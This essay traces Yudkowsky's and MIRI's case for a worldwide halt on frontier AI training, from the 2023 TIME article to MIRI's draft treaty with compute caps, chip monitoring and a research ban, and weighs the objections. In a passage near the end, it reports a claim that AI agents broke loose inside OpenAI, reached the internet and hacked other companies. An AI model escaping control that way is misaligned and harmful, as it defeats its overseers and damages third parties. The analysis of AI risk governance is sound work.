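In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing but did not sign. In an article that TIME published on 29 March, he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more. He then listed what he thought governments would actually have to do:

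- Stop all new large training runs, the computations that produce AI models, indefinitely and worldwide. Governments and militaries would get no exemption. He would have liked to allow AIs trained only on biology, and not on text from the internet, but would give this up if it complicated matters at all.
- Shut down all the large GPU clusters, where companies train the most powerful models.
- Set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and lower it as algorithms improve. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, the ceiling would have to fall about a thousandfold in ten years just to hold capabilities still.
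- Track every GPU sold, and make immediate agreements between countries so that the forbidden work does not simply move. The United States would have to convince China that it was not seeking an advantage.
- Enforce all this by war if necessary. If a country outside the agreement is building a cluster, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

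The last measure replaces unanimous consent, which Yudkowsky had always said was unobtainable. In a clarification on 31 March, he still wrote that the plan would not be "imaginable or viable" if every country had to sign voluntarily. Returning to a case he had left open in 2021, he added that a coalition prepared to bomb data centres and risk retaliation could perhaps survive even if Russia refused to join.

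### Objections and clarifications

The proposed airstrikes appalled many readers. According to VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research. He denied this and said he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should destroy a dangerous data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened a nuclear response. The text of the article supports his account, though a conventional attack on a nuclear power could still begin a nuclear war.

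Yudkowsky replied on 30 March to those who accused him of advocating violence, saying that every law and treaty ultimately relies on force. He had described the force his proposal might require so that opponents could argue honestly that it was too much, and he thought lawful force by states was importantly different from what people usually call violence.

A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* objected to asking governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes, and saw this as an example of the "naive utilitarianism" that leads people to do crazy-sounding things. Yudkowsky thought the advance commitment made war less likely. He argued that if the allies really would bomb a Russian cluster, Russia needed to know this before building one, and he blamed both world wars on a lack of such clarity.

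Critics also noted that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. He agreed, and called an alliance that would strike non-signatories "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. But that was a single raid on a country without nuclear weapons, while his plan requires a threat that remains credible against nuclear powers for decades. Whether that threat is worth making depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably find his plan more frightening than AI.

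At a White House briefing two days after the article appeared, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy quoted its warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die." The transcript in Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* notes laughter after the quotation.

Another objection to a halt was that alignment research needs capable models to study, as Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, published that September. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and Belrose thought their work, including MIRI's, had been poor as a result. This is a serious objection to a pause meant to give alignment researchers more time, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's version, because by then he was not mainly relying on those researchers.

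### Why Yudkowsky changed his position

Yudkowsky's despair of solving alignment does not fully explain why he came to call for a halt. In September 2021 he already saw no way out through hard work, yet he still asked what a delay would be for. In his clarifications to the TIME article, he called the halt an "ultimate last resort" and said he had spent twenty years trying to have other options because he doubted that a halt was really available.

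In 2023, by his own account, Yudkowsky saw a new reaction from outsiders. Friends told him that people hearing about the danger for the first time were saying "maybe we should not build AGI, then", which gave him "a tiny flash of hope". In an interview recorded the day after the article appeared, he said he had assumed that the idea had no popular support, and that he might have been wrong. He still expected everyone to die, and did not conclude that governments would act. His estimate of what was politically possible had changed only a little, but enough for him to think it foolish not to say what ought to be done.

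Yudkowsky also now hoped the delay would be used to augment human intelligence, because, he said in the interview, alignment would not be solved in a few years. That was why he had wanted to exempt biological AI from the ban. A long enough halt would answer his old objection that AI would arrive before augmentation, though he doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people to grow up.

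By 2023 the most capable AIs came from huge clusters of specialised chips, which inspectors can find much more easily than a hacker in a basement. Every technical measure in the article relies on this, which helps to explain why Yudkowsky's plan might work. It may also have led him to propose the plan, but that is only an inference. He did not say in the article or in the clarifications that it had changed his mind, and nine months earlier he had cited the spread of GPUs as a reason why a decision not to build AGI would fail.

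### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI changed its strategy during 2023. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why in the January 2024 update, and his reasons closely match Yudkowsky's. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and its public communication had gone better than expected. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some staff more than they anticipated. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and US Senate leader Chuck Schumer had opened a forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom.

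MIRI's first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless or malicious hands. MIRI's staff wrote in the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the halt should last "for a very long time", long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward. If governments would not yet agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later. It thought these efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to do so.

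The institute continued some alignment research but doubted that it would succeed unless policy gave researchers more time. Yudkowsky and Soares went further, arguing that people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human minds first and leave the problem to the enhanced people. In 2008, Yudkowsky had refused to stop work and wait for such people.

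Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought that the institute was best at research, and that over the next one to three years it would achieve more by influencing the laboratories and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation.

In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, published in May, MIRI (2024) said its goal was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It chose to be blunt because it believed policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative was death for everyone, including their own children. It also repeated that never building smarter-than-human AI would be "tragic", so it was still asking for a delay, though possibly a very long one.

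Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that a plan of this kind can take decades of campaigning. At the start of 2024, MIRI's communications team had two people. One project they were considering was a short book for general readers, which came out in 2025.

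## The halt proposed in 2025–2026 and the problem of cheaper computing

The short book that MIRI had been considering became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder). Their policy develops the one in the TIME article. Governments would move all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs to places where inspectors from several countries could monitor it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient and powerful AI methods. If a country built a data centre outside the agreement and ignored all warnings, the other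 countries would destroy it.

A month earlier, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, had said that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. It did not forecast that governments would impose a halt. Even so, the claim differs greatly from Yudkowsky's view in 2008, when he thought that halting a technology tended to require an impossible strategy.

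Four members of MIRI's technical governance team then worked out the details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary published in November. They called the treaty's numbers best guesses.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues accept the premise behind Yudkowsky's 2008 objection, that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that brings in or suppresses everyone else. Members could buy AI chips and the machines that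 make them, while outsiders generally could not, which gives other governments a reason to join. The plan needs almost perfect compliance, but it can begin once the United States and China agree.

Those two governments would form an executive council and decide by consensus. The head of its technical body could lower a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The need for consensus may be a serious weakness, because the limits have to fall as AI methods improve, a point Yudkowsky had made in TIME. Two rivals would have to keep agreeing to lower them, possibly for decades.

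The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers could use up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to open their code and data to review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10^24 would be illegal, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Some developers had already exceeded this cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

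Under the proposed halt, people could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and governments cannot recall the ones that developers have released for anyone to download.

Countries would have 120 days to find and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and to move it into a declared facility if necessary. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, but inspectors would check what they were being used for, for example by measuring their power use or rerunning declared computations. Scher and colleagues wanted inspectors on site at first, because they thought secure monitoring built into the chips was probably two to five years away.

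The coalition would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to detect violations. If anyone openly defied the agreement, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to "other means at their disposal", which is vaguer than Yudkowsky's reference to airstrikes.

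### How far chips can be controlled

The lone hacker in Yudkowsky's 2001 argument has not appeared so far, because developers made AI more capable largely by using more chips, and the best chips are hard to make. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines needed to make these processors. China has its own emerging supply chain, but a new producer would find it hard to build one in secret.

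Hibbard was therefore right in 2003 that governments could control computing through the chip factories. But that control has since become harder. His limit of about 10^15 operations per second is roughly the speed of one H100, and the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the main cap of 10^24, assuming the chips run at half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format. On the same assumptions, the chips would reach the 10^23 limit on retraining an existing model in about 73 days. An unregistered cluster is therefore poorly suited to training a large model from scratch, but fairly practical for modifying a model that someone else has released.

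A cheat would also use more than 16 chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would reach the main cap in about 117 days. A cluster of 1,000 would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and reach the cap in about 12 days. With the methods of 2025, the result would probably be a weaker model than DeepSeek-R1. How dangerous a model trained this way would be later depends on how fast the methods improve.

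### How fast the limits would wear out

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every T months and the price of compute halves every H months, then after t months the cost of that capability has fallen by a factor of 2^(t/T + t/H).

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year, which makes T about 7.6 months. Patel and Han (2026) give a newer, slower estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using the publicly known designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, which makes T about 13 months.

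The table assumes that H is 24 months, in line with Moore's law. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The last two columns give the time 16 H100s would need to match what a 10^24 FLOP training run achieves at the start of the halt.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after ten years of a run that now costs $100 million | Time on 16 H100s after three years | Time on 16 H100s after five years |
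|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Scher and colleagues) | $53 | 27 days | 3 days |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | $5,600 | 110 days | 31 days |
| None (research stops completely) | $3.1 million | 2 years | 2 years |

Algorithmic progress matters far more here than the price of chips. If chip prices halve every two years, that alone cuts the cost of a training run 32-fold in a decade, but the run takes just as long on a cluster of fixed computing power. Cheaper chips do put such a cluster within more people's reach. The price of computing power equal to 16 H100s would fall from $500,000 to about $16,000, and Scher and colleagues could no longer say that very few individuals own that much.

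The threefold rate may overstate what someone with a small cluster could do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations that are valuable in large training runs help very little in small ones, and some do harm. Patel and Han avoid part of this problem because they measured small runs directly, though theirs used no more than 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the cap. They also left out the later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress.

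There is also evidence that progress has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) studied log-perplexity figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

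This does not mean that T has become seven times shorter, because log-perplexity also falls when a developer uses more compute. The forum user gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years, and then combined two years of ordinary research with the delayed growth in compute. If so, the jump is weak evidence about the rate of progress in the years ahead. Still, the draft leaves little margin for a faster rate. If the compute needed fell ninefold a year instead of threefold, the 27 days in the table would become one day.

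### Why the draft restricts research

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower the cluster size at which monitoring starts by two-thirds each year to get the same assurance. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to less than one chip after three years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. They propose restricting research to prevent this.

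Sudden improvements are also a danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. Another such idea could arrive with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than current methods, which would make the chip controls much less useful. This is close to the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2001, except that an insight, rather than cheap hardware, would let a small group succeed.

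A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because inspectors cannot count ideas. Scher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, but this helps only while the research needs people. Their draft mainly controls training, but they warned that governments would also have to control the use of AIs once existing models could automate much of AI research or do catastrophic harm just by running.

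This gap is more pressing a year later. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model with the hacking ability of a nation state. They also wrote that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet, and that by July the agents were hacking other companies. A halt that began now and let everyone keep running existing models would preserve much more dangerous systems than the halt its drafters had in mind. Scher and colleagues had expected their plan to be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but said that delay could change this.

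### Secret projects, refusals and the powers of enforcement

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties and has probably limited the number of nuclear states. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. This is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, but by the reasoning of Scher and colleagues, a single such failure with superintelligence could end humanity, so the coalition would have to do much better than the treaty that is its main model.

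A state that refused to join could not easily buy chips. The coalition could see it building a large data centre and use sanctions or sabotage long before the work was finished. A secret project inside a leading member state would be harder to deal with, since that state would already have the chips and the experts and might hinder the inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to predict how well their measures would work, and that leaving chips in place shortens the time a defector would need. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

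Critics also fear that governments might abuse the powers they would need to track researchers, inspect private computers and forbid some kinds of publication. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They add that governments already restrict nuclear research and inspect nuclear plants. This answer works for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is distant or unlikely would be accepting surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that might never come. The surveillance would also have to become more intrusive over time if some research continued despite the ban.

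### What piles up during a halt

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has objected that cheap hardware and better methods accumulate during a pause. When the pause ends, developers can use them all at once, and capabilities may then grow faster than they would have without one. By the formula above, if governments stopped large training runs for ten years but left research and chip-making alone, at the threefold rate a dollar would buy almost two million times as much effective computing power on the day they lifted the ban.

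Companies discussing milder limits face the same problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that AI developers agree on common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their AIs well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that measuring text prediction leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward. Lorica (2026), summarising Anthropic's concerns in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, explains that developers would have an incentive to push that stage harder. They could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

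In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would leave uncontrolled. Among downloadable reasoning models whose underlying models predicted text equally well, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best downloadable models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

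Shah's objection is therefore strong against a pause that covers only large training runs, but much weaker against the draft. If the research ban held, only the fall in chip prices would accumulate, reaching about 32-fold in ten years on the assumption above. That equals two to two and a half years of normal growth in training compute, which developers were recently increasing four- or fivefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The council could reduce the effect further by limiting chip production, and could lift the caps in steps. But all of this depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

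### What the time would be for

Opponents also complain that nobody has said how the world would use the time. Scher and colleagues do give conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers would need a several-year record of solving the problems they set themselves, and experts would have to agree that the methods work. Governments would also need controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the AI. These conditions describe success but not how researchers would achieve it.

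Some AI companies hope to have AIs do the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level AIs could solve the problem quickly, or that anyone could be confident those AIs were trustworthy. More capable AIs would be better at the research but more dangerous to build.

Yudkowsky and Soares instead hope that human intelligence augmentation will produce people clever and careful enough to see which alignment ideas will fail before anyone tests them on a superintelligence. This plan works only if the halt lasts until augmentation is available.

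A halt might not last long enough for human augmentation to help. Steven Byrnes thinks a halt would provide perhaps a decade or two. Children born through embryo selection or gene editing today would be at least in their twenties before they could do leading research, and researchers would first have to develop the methods and show that they are safe. On that schedule, a 20-year halt would end too early. Methods that work on adults would be faster, but they would have to produce a very large improvement, since Yudkowsky argued that a merely high IQ adds little. Augmentation gives the halt a purpose but requires it to last for several decades, when the limits on chips and research would be under the most strain.

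### Where governments stand

No government has adopted anything like the draft. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The same month, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that AI companies have agreed under a White House accord to establish safety standards.

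The public is more receptive than Yudkowsky assumed before 2023. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Holding that opinion is not the same as supporting a halt of several decades, and many of these respondents may be worried about jobs or electricity rather than extinction.

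In November 2026, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Under the draft, the coalition cannot begin without the United States.
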